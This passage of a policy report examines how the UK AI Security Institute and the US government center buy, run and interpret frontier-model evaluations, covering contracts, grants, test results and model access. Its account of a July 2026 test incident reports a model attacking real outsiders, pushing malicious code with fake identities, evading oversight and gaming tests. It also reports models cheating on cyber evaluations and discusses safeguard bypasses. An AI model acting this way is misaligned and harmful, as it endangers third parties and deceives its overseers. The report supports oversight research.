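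The work on critical infrastructure is closer to policy research. AISI commissioned it to track the risks of using advanced AI in essential services (AISI, 2026), and Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists RAND Europe as the supplier. Government departments and regulators were meant to use the resulting methods to prepare for those risks.

Together, the seven contracts are worth about £13.4 million over roughly two and a half years, or a fifth of AISI's funding for a single year. This total leaves out some suppliers, including the company that built AISI's simulated networks for cyber tests, and AISI may spend less than a contract's stated value.

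AISI has also bought help with procurement. In the tender *AI Strategic Business Partner*, it sought a supplier to help it work with the AI market as it contracted partners to develop evaluations. It asked for "flexibility and pace", which suggests that finding and managing so many contractors burdened its staff.

### Grants and government partners

Grants give AISI less control than contracts because researchers propose their own projects. AISI's first grant scheme covered "systemic" safety, meaning society's ability to withstand failures or misuse of AI. It chose 20 projects and offered up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and nonprofits between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on AI safety and security. AISI's *Grants* promises shortlisted applicants a "research sponsor" from the institute's staff to help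 them improve their proposals. AISI normally pays the winners monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones.

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the scheme's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and put the fund at £27 million. AISI says awards made in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. It also offers researchers computing power and advice from its alignment team, but some of that team have since left to found or join Resolution, so the institute has fewer people to give advice.

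OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. The money goes to outside researchers, not AISI's testers, but the institute now shares a research programme with companies whose models it tests. If OpenAI withdrew after a damaging test result, AISI would have to find new money or fund fewer projects.

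AISI also gets help from within the British state. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, on how defenders can use advanced AI and how people should report weaknesses in AI safeguards. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body. These organisations employ security-cleared specialists who know how attackers operate, so AISI does not have to recruit an expert in every weapon or hacking method.

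That kind of borrowing counts against the expertise-gap premise, because a state that uses experts from its own intelligence agencies is still using public expertise, even if they work for another department.

### One evaluation from specification to result

In November 2024 AISI offered outsiders a bounty for new tests of whether AI systems could carry out risky tasks without human help, such as copying themselves across the internet. A bounty pays for finished work that meets set criteria. The scheme's published rules describe each stage of buying an evaluation.

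AISI chose the subject and wrote the specification. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. If AISI approved the design, the applicants received £2,000 for computing and began building. The application deadline was originally 30 November, but AISI extended it by two weeks because interest was higher than expected. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025.

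*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and five others, required builders to use AISI's Inspect software and make scoring fully automatic. Builders also had to include a unique string of characters, which would help reveal whether a developer had later trained a model on the test. They had to show that a frontier model or a person could complete at least one version of the task. Otherwise, a model might fail because the task was impossible, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it lacked a dangerous skill.

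The builder could use a model already on the market to check that the test worked, so access to an unreleased model was not needed. The builder read the logs for broken tools and other faults, then gave an AISI reviewer access to a private copy of the code. After approval, AISI added the test to its private collection and took over its maintenance.

From then on, AISI could run the test on new models, including any that companies showed it before release. The outside builder's code would score each attempt, but AISI's staff would decide what the scores meant and whether to publish them. The builder therefore neither saw the unreleased models nor judged how dangerous they were.

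Outsiders still influenced the result, because whoever writes the scoring code decides what counts as success. Black and colleagues warned that an overly strict answer format could make a model look less capable than it was. They also advised builders to consult an expert in the field, who might know of a tool that made the task much easier. AISI had to catch any remaining mistakes, so it needed reviewers who could read the code and understand the risk.

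### What is cheaper or faster outside

AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful task. A mid-career AISI researcher on £110,000 costs about £128,000 a year with pension contributions, or about £78 an hour over 1,650 working hours, before payroll tax and office costs. An outside developer is more expensive by the hour, but AISI pays the bounty only for work it accepts and has no salary to pay afterwards. Bounties make sense for skills AISI needs for a few weeks, while hiring is cheaper if it can keep someone busy all year.

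Using contractors can also save time. Pattern Labs started work about two weeks after DSIT awarded its contract, while AISI was still recruiting its first researchers. Ghanem (2025) explained in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that companies often give AISI only a short time with a model before release. AISI therefore favoured automated tests early on. A contractor can build such a test months in advance, and AISI's staff can run it as soon as a model arrives.

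However, AISI could not simply buy finished products. Many of its early cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a server to find hidden text. These are easy to mark, but people who solve public challenges often post the answers online, and the answers may end up in a model's training data. AISI commissioned its own challenges even before it adapted public ones, because it thought it had a better idea of the risks it wanted to measure.

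Capture-the-flag challenges were also too simple. According to Ghanem, most used only the Linux operating system and let every machine on the network see every other. Few included the monitoring that would catch a real intruder. AISI wanted cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to explore, choosing among many routes and avoiding detection. But suppliers had designed the existing ranges to train people or to test an older kind of AI.

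Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. If so, higher public salaries would not solve the problem quickly, and a private regulator would have to compete for the same people.

AISI also had outside help with its research on multi-step cyberattacks. It set out what it needed, the security company SpecterOps designed and built the cyber ranges, and AISI tested seven models on two of them. AISI thanks the company for this work in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page on which SpecterOps advertises its ranges. SpecterOps now advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, so later buyers may not need ranges built from scratch.

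### What an institute needs to keep

Some work is hard to contract out because it is secret. A contractor needs its own cleared staff to help with a classified test, and AI companies may be reluctant to let another business see an unreleased model. Stotles' *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* reproduces a tender in which AISI bought help with chemistry and biology tests. The supplier would help check automatic marking, support uplift studies and test whether models complied with harmful requests. Outsiders can do much of this work without learning everything the government knows about a particular weapon.

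Continuity is another reason to keep work in-house. In June 2026 DSIT awarded Avella Security a short contract to continue security and programme support inside AISI, citing the need for "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026). When a department cannot pause a contractor's work, the contractor has a strong position in the next negotiation. The contractor's employees may also take their knowledge with them when the contract ends.

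Governments that contract out evaluations most need to keep the expertise to judge the work. If a contractor reports that a model failed 95 per cent of its cyber tasks, the model may be harmless, or the contractor may have given it too little time or a broken tool. A government without its own experts cannot tell which explanation is right, and may not know to ask. It also cannot specify the tests well, so the contractor ends up deciding which risks the government should worry about.

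DSIT's award criteria reflect this difference. In the competition that Rethink Priorities won, DSIT gave 70 per cent of the marks to quality, 20 per cent to price and 10 per cent to social value. For Prolific's contract, it listed price as the only criterion. An official with no technical training can compare the cost of recruiting 1,000 people, but judging which of 18 bidders would do the work best requires someone who understands AI evaluation.

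### Borrowed expertise at the US center

The US center, then called CAISI, looked for help from guest researchers and nonprofits as well as federal recruits. A guest researcher works at NIST but usually stays on another employer's payroll. This could bring in people who would not accept a federal salary, if their employer can spare them.

NIST also borrows staff through its Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), in which universities employ researchers who work on NIST projects. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), an advert for a post supporting NIST's AI evaluation programmes, asked for a bachelor's degree in social science or a related subject and an understanding of American politics. The recruit would help finish publications, sort through public comments and review legislation. Such adverts suggest that PREP researchers do not help test frontier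 models.

In August, George Washington University advertised a senior PREP post that was much more technical, but the job was to develop AI for protecting factories and infrastructure, which is not the US center's main work. Pay may also limit the programme. STEM Fellowship's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003666)* offered $40,000 to $60,000 for an earlier post in AI evaluation, at most half the lowest salary in the US center's range for technical staff. Neither of the university's adverts lists American citizenship as a requirement, so PREP might in principle give NIST access to foreign researchers it cannot ordinarily hire.

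The consortium that NIST set up alongside the center began with about 200 companies, universities and other organisations and grew to about 280. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which made it hard to know what the members had done.

NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and gave it six task groups, including one on evaluation methods and a revived one on chemical and biological security. NIST expected work to "resume in earnest" in August, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. It screens applicants and accepts qualified organisations first come, first served. Each organisation's agreement must list every individual who contributes, and members may describe their role in public only in wording that NIST has approved.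 PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) reports that any national security research would take place in separate groups, whose members NIST would choose. The consortium may help NIST write measurement standards, but its membership figures are not evidence that the center can test a dangerous model.

The TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together national security experts from across the federal government, is a better example of useful borrowing. When NIST announced it in November 2024, its members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. The laboratories are large public research centres, some of which design nuclear weapons, so they have scientists and secure facilities that a small testing body could never afford.

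NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that evaluators from across government could take part in CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. NIST did not say how much of the work its own staff did, but help from other agencies would help explain the total.

In March 2026 the center also began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping sensitive data private (Collins 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). Such methods could help when a company will not reveal its model and the government will not reveal its test questions.

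In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center. The center no longer publishes its own research, but its partners can make some of the work public. Outsiders then have to rely on a company's account of a government project.

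### Evaluators who also sell to AI companies

Many of the best outside evaluators work for AI companies as well as governments. SpecterOps offers its ranges to both. Irregular, which worked with AISI on a study of how computing budgets affect cyber tests, has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale has closer ties to the industry because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025.

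A supplier that hopes for more work from an AI company has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The company is also likely to be a more valuable customer than the government in the long run. Even without falsifying a result, the supplier could choose an easier test or describe a worrying score mildly. SpecterOps says its ranges are "neutral" and favour no developer's model, but that claim comes from its own marketing.

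The supplier might also sell similar tests to the government and to the company the government is testing. If the company's engineers practise on nearly the same cyber range, their model may do better at the official test without becoming better at cyberattacks in general. They could also train it to refuse those particular tasks, which would make it look safer than it is. AISI reduces this risk by keeping its autonomy tests private, but a contractor's employees still know what is in the tests they built.

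Suppliers that also work for AI companies, like former company staff, bring experience of how safeguards fail. Banning suppliers from working for both AISI and the companies would exclude many of the most experienced people and leave AISI with suppliers who had never seen an advanced model before its release. DSIT did not make independence from AI companies a separate criterion when awarding its contract for cyber and autonomy evaluations, although the contract's terms may deal with conflicts of interest.

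AISI's division of the work is a reasonable compromise. If a contractor builds a test and AISI runs it, the contractor has less opportunity to favour a client, and AISI can compare the result with those of other tests. The conflict of interest is more serious when the AI company chooses and pays the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. That leaves out AISI and the US center, but companies do choose most of the private evaluators who assess their models. They would also choose among private regulators if governments licensed them.

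### Does buying expertise mean the state lacks it?

A supporter of the expertise-gap premise can point to AISI's first months. DSIT awarded two contracts without competition, and in one case said nobody else could do the work. Later in 2024, AISI still needed outsiders to expand its collection of tests quickly. These purchases suggest that the government lacked skills it needed and could not hire for them fast enough.

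These contracts are weaker evidence that AISI could not acquire those skills. Its technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026, and they wrote specifications, reviewed outsiders' code and ran the finished tests. Capable organisations commonly buy in specialised or temporary work. AI companies, for example, hire outside red-teamers despite having their own AI expertise. Prolific's contract is not evidence of a shortage of machine-learning experts, since it mainly paid for ordinary people's time.

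AISI appears mostly to have bought work rather than judgement, so its contracts give little support to the absolute claim. Much of the help for the American center came from other federal agencies, which have real expertise, but without published research or staff numbers it is harder to tell whether the center could still check a partner's work on its own.

The contracts give some support to the comparative claim, because private suppliers built things that AISI could not have built as quickly. But the government often decided what they should build, and its money helped create the market. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe a group of British research organisations and testing companies that grew up around AISI and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for private evaluators,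 and Britain's national accreditation body to then certify those evaluators.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that becoming a research funder would overstretch AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. AISI already runs several grant schemes, and each one takes time from researchers who could be testing models. More outside help can therefore leave AISI with less expertise for its own work, unless it hires more people to supervise the outsiders.

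## Model evaluations by government teams

AISI can pay a contractor to build a test, but its own staff have to run it and decide what the result means. AISI's published evaluations are the best evidence of whether the researchers it hired do useful work. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

### How an institute tests a frontier model

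An evaluation starts with a harm the government wants to understand, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network. The testers work out which skills it takes to cause that harm and write tasks to test each one.

AISI uses several kinds of test, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The cheapest are questions and hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. In longer written tasks, the model produces something like a laboratory protocol, and in agent tasks it works through many steps in a simulated environment. AISI also has experts attack a model's safeguards and runs studies with human volunteers. It normally repeats each task ten times per model, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

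Testers must then draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They may give the model better instructions, extra software tools or more computing time, and may ask the developer to switch off filters that block dangerous requests. These choices can greatly change the result. In late 2024 the best supporting software raised average success on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, by almost 40 per cent.

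Computing costs can also limit testing. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a simulated network attack, so ten attempts cost roughly as much as a day of a mid-career researcher's time. At those prices, a shortage of researchers would limit AISI's testing sooner than the cost of running models would.

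Testers also need to know how well people do on the same tasks. AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with relevant doctorates or equivalent experience. For many cyber tasks, it relies on experts' estimates of how long a person would need, which is cheaper but less reliable than timing someone.

The results go to the developer and to the government. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI uses them in its daily contact with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. It publishes some results but withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

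### Two years of results

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, was AISI's first public analysis of how models had changed since it began testing.

| Area | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | 42% in mid-2025 |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
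| Open-ended biology questions | Below the expert score in 2022 | Up to 60% above the expert score in 2025 |

Experts answered only 38 per cent of the biology questions correctly, so a model that beat them by 60 per cent scored about 61 per cent. Each of the two science tests has more than 280 questions, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Answering questions is still far from making a weapon. When AISI asked models to design plasmids, the small loops of DNA that genetic engineers use, the models could find the right sequences online but struggled to complete a design, sometimes joining the pieces in the wrong order.

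AISI also estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, if today's models can complete one-hour tasks, models two years from now would be able to complete eight-hour tasks. AISI took the method from METR, whose research suggests that the trend holds in many fields. AISI reported that the doubling had become faster by the spring of 2026.

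In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles. According to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model was also the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

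These measurements are useful, but outsiders cannot rerun tests that AISI keeps private. The simulated networks also lack defenders who might notice an intruder, so a model that completes an attack on one might still fail to break into a well-protected company.

AISI's research on persuasion has had more outside scrutiny because the journal *Science* published it in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given instructions on how to argue. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Few regulators publish original experiments on this scale, and the study shows that AISI can do social science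 as well as security testing.

### Measuring how far Chinese models are behind

AISI and the US center have both tried to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind closed models, which only their developers control. A developer can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but it cannot recall an open-weight one. Defenders can therefore use the lag to estimate how long they have before a dangerous skill becomes available without safeguards.

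AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty. AISI then ran the models on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones". For each Chinese model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

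The US center, then called CAISI, assessed the same two models separately. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was comparable to a closed model from February 2026 in cyber skills and to one from December 2025 in overall ability.

| Chinese model | AISI: short cyber tasks | AISI: simulated network | US center |
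|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind | Just under 7 months behind | Cyber: 4 months; overall: 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months behind | Worse than a model released 7 months earlier | Overall: 8 months |

The two institutes reached almost the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber skills using largely different tests, and both matched it to Claude Opus 4.6. The center used 285 hacking puzzles and a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The agreement is good evidence that neither result was due to the particular test questions used, though the institutes cooperate and use some of the same software.

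The lag of four to seven months that AISI found for open models is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But AISI treats its results on networks as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

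The center's method allows it to compare models that attempted different tasks. It uses item response theory, which some school examinations also rely on, to estimate a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model. The ability scores follow a simple rule:

ratio of the odds of success = 10^(difference in ability ÷ 400)

If an older model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the same task about 91 per cent of the time.

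CAISI also checked claims by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, which had placed the model's programming ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on a private test, written by CAISI staff, that asks a model to rewrite a program in another language.

The center's scores show why a private test is useful. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On the center's private test, they scored 42 and 78. Leaked answers may not fully explain the wider gap, because the two tests measure somewhat different skills. Still, a customer who saw only the public scores would think the models were much closer than they are.

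To test Z.ai's model fairly, the center reproduced two of the company's published results to check its setup, and used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. In the safety tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that another evaluation had likewise found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on capability but far behind on safety.

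The two institutes have also tested models together. In late 2024 they evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and in July 2026 they concluded that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber skills.

### Cheating and studies of human uplift

High scores can mislead, as can low ones. A model asked to break into a server may instead find a published solution online, and an automatic marker will give it full credit. The US center's page features a research post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

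Testers can catch cheating by reading the transcripts, which record each step a model took. A long test produces too much text for people to read in full, so AISI has built software that searches transcripts for suspicious behaviour. An organisation that only collected final scores would miss the cheating, which is one reason evaluation needs skilled staff even when scoring is automated.

Cheating is less of a worry in an uplift study, because the researchers measure what people achieve with a model's help. They give some volunteers access to the model and others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the two groups in how many people complete the task.

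On 24 November 2026 the center published a draft guide to such studies. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is short for super intelligence and means AI. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. The draft is an exception to the halt in the center's research publications, as is the center's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST has also announced.

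Guidance would be useful because uplift studies are easy to get wrong. If 30 of 100 volunteers succeed with a model and 20 of another 100 succeed without it, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the researchers could not rule out that the model was no help. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 10-point difference, they would need nearly 300 people in each group. AISI's planned average of 200 participants is enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

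NIST has also published guidance on the statistics of evaluations, and argues in one publication that testers should state which statistical model they use to analyse results. The international network of AI institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. None of this guidance is binding, but a future regulator could use it to write requirements that inspectors can check.

### Inspect and the people who use it

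AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in the spring of 2024. A researcher writes a task and a scoring rule, and Inspect gives the task to a model, lets the model use tools, records what it does and scores the result. The researcher can then run the same test on another company's model with little extra work. AISI later published dozens of ready-made evaluations and, in June 2026, more of the software behind its research.

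Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. The US center rebuilt the Chrome test in Inspect for its assessment of GLM-5.2. METR also runs Inspect.

Hadfield and Clark argued that public employees lack the incentives to invent new regulatory technology. Inspect is a clear counterexample, because people outside government have chosen to use it. It is free, so its popularity does not show that users would have paid for it, and a private company might have built something better. But a public team saw what evaluators needed and built it within about six months of AISI's founding.

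Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Inspect also reduces the cost of entering the market for evaluations. If governments licensed private regulators, many of those regulators might start with government-written software.

### What developers have changed

Evaluations do more good if developers act on them. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, write that AISI found "dozens" through testing before release. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the faults were, because a trick that makes a chatbot swear would count the same as one that makes it explain how to build a weapon.

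The government says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI helps companies fix such faults before their models are widely used. The companies' own accounts are more specific. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the US center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the agent's session, a method that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

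Anthropic wrote in the same month that government testers had found a general method of getting past its safeguards. It redesigned part of the safeguard system instead of blocking only that method. Companies gain from being seen to cooperate with governments, but they also had to admit that outsiders had found serious faults their own staff had missed.

AISI's tests also suggest that some safeguards have improved. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards for certain malicious requests. Companies had their own reasons to strengthen those safeguards, so the improvement cannot be attributed to AISI alone.

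In these examples, the companies fixed a product. None of them delayed or withheld a model because of a government tester's findings, a voluntary step that would be much more expensive.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI also tests models' alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. Three months later, a model in one of AISI's cyber tests attacked people outside the test.

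On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that researchers had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

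In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on someone outside the institute being alert.

AISI's own choices had made the incident possible. It had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Both were common practice. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the task. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since it sometimes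 occurred even when the model had correct instructions.

Oversight was also weak. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and general security monitoring detected the activity. AISI's staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI made these mistakes even though it had the expertise to see the danger. It had published tools for isolating AI agents in August 2025 and a test of whether agents could escape isolation in March 2026, and it already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. A week before the alarm, it had published its finding that models cheated in all its cyber tests, which was a warning that they would look for routes their testers had not intended. But AISI had no procedure that made somebody reconsider its decision to allow open internet access. It admitted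 that it had judged such access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

### What the reviews found

AISI made the incident public a week after discovering it and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI reported on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its testing, about two months after the incident. It also planned an independent review by METR, a private organisation.

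On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of Mythos 5's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's team recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

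Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If regulators let companies excuse every bad result by arguing that the model knew it was in a test, no test of behaviour would ever count against a company.

Anthropic judged its model's conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better.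 The two possible reasons are better training and greater awareness of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, the newer models might behave worse in ordinary use than in a test.

This disagreement is evidence of AISI's independence. Its researchers had the skill to run their own experiments on a company's model, so they did not have to accept the company's interpretation. They also designed a new test based on the incident. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

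AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A public regulator would need to meet that standard from the start, because a company whose model failed a test could challenge the result by pointing to a careless set-up.

Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cyber tests. It traced all four to evaluations that one outside partner had built. Unlike AISI, which knew that its models were online, the partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

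These incidents do not show whether public or private testers are safer. Their error rates are not comparable, because AISI reported on 122 runs of one exercise, whereas Anthropic searched a huge collection of transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a second check. But the private partner's mistakes count against the idea that moving evaluations out of government would, by itself, have prevented an incident like AISI's.

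## Access to unreleased models

AISI could run its pre-deployment tests only because AI companies chose to let it use unreleased models. In September 2026 it lost part of that access, although its researchers were as skilled as before.

### What testers need from a developer

Testers need a model early enough for the developer to fix what they find. A developer can sometimes fix a fault quickly, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but redesigning a safeguard or retraining a model takes longer. If testers receive a model three days before launch and find a serious fault, the company must either postpone the launch or release the model with the fault. Testers also need to know whether they have the final version, because their results may not apply to the released model if the developer keeps training it after testing begins.

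They need time and computing power as well, to give the model enough attempts at each task. If a model has probability p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that completes a cyberattack in an average of one in 20 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so testers who stopped after ten would probably never see it succeed. They would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success, while a criminal could keep trying for months. Testers can run many attempts at once, but only if the developer lets them send enough requests to its servers.

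Some tests require a version of the model without its safeguards. If a chatbot refuses a tester's request to write attack software, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's skill. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards off and 4 per cent with them on. Nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, so anyone who found a reliable way past them would have a very capable assistant. A thief who stole the model might be able to remove them altogether. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that leading AI companies are not secure enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

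Testing alone cannot show everything the developer knows about a model, such as what data it was trained on, how it did in the company's own tests and what went wrong when staff first used it. Without that information, a tester may not realise that the model has already seen the test questions.

### Levels of access

These needs correspond to different levels of access. A company may grant one level without the others.

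| What testers get | What they can find out | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The released product, on the same terms as any customer | What users can get the model to do | What it can do without safeguards |
| The same product before release | The same, in time for the developer to fix faults | What it can do without safeguards |
| A version with safeguards off | Roughly how much it could help someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them, unless testers have the protected version too |
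| The model's written reasoning and the developer's records | Whether the model seemed to notice the test, and whether the company's own results agree | Whether the records are complete |
| The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | What someone could make it do by retraining it, and something of how it works inside | How the company uses it internally |
| A continuing presence inside the company | Whether staff follow the company's safety plan between releases | Anything staff conceal |

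Testers with only the released product can report that they failed to get dangerous help from it. To conclude that the model probably could not give such help, they need a version without safeguards and enough attempts to find the model's limits. The difference matters most when a company justifies weak safeguards by arguing that its model lacks dangerous skills.

Government testers can have deeper technical access to Chinese models than to American ones. AISI and the US center did not need permission to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because anyone can download their weights. But testers who download a model still cannot see the developer's records, and they get the model too late to stop its release.

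American developers have good reasons to limit access to their closed models. Every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen, so a company may prefer testers to use the model on its own servers. A model without safeguards can also do damage during a test. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the summer's incidents with AI agents all arose in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. One of those incidents was AISI's own. A developer could reasonably ask how testers will contain a model before switching off its safeguards.

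### The voluntary agreements

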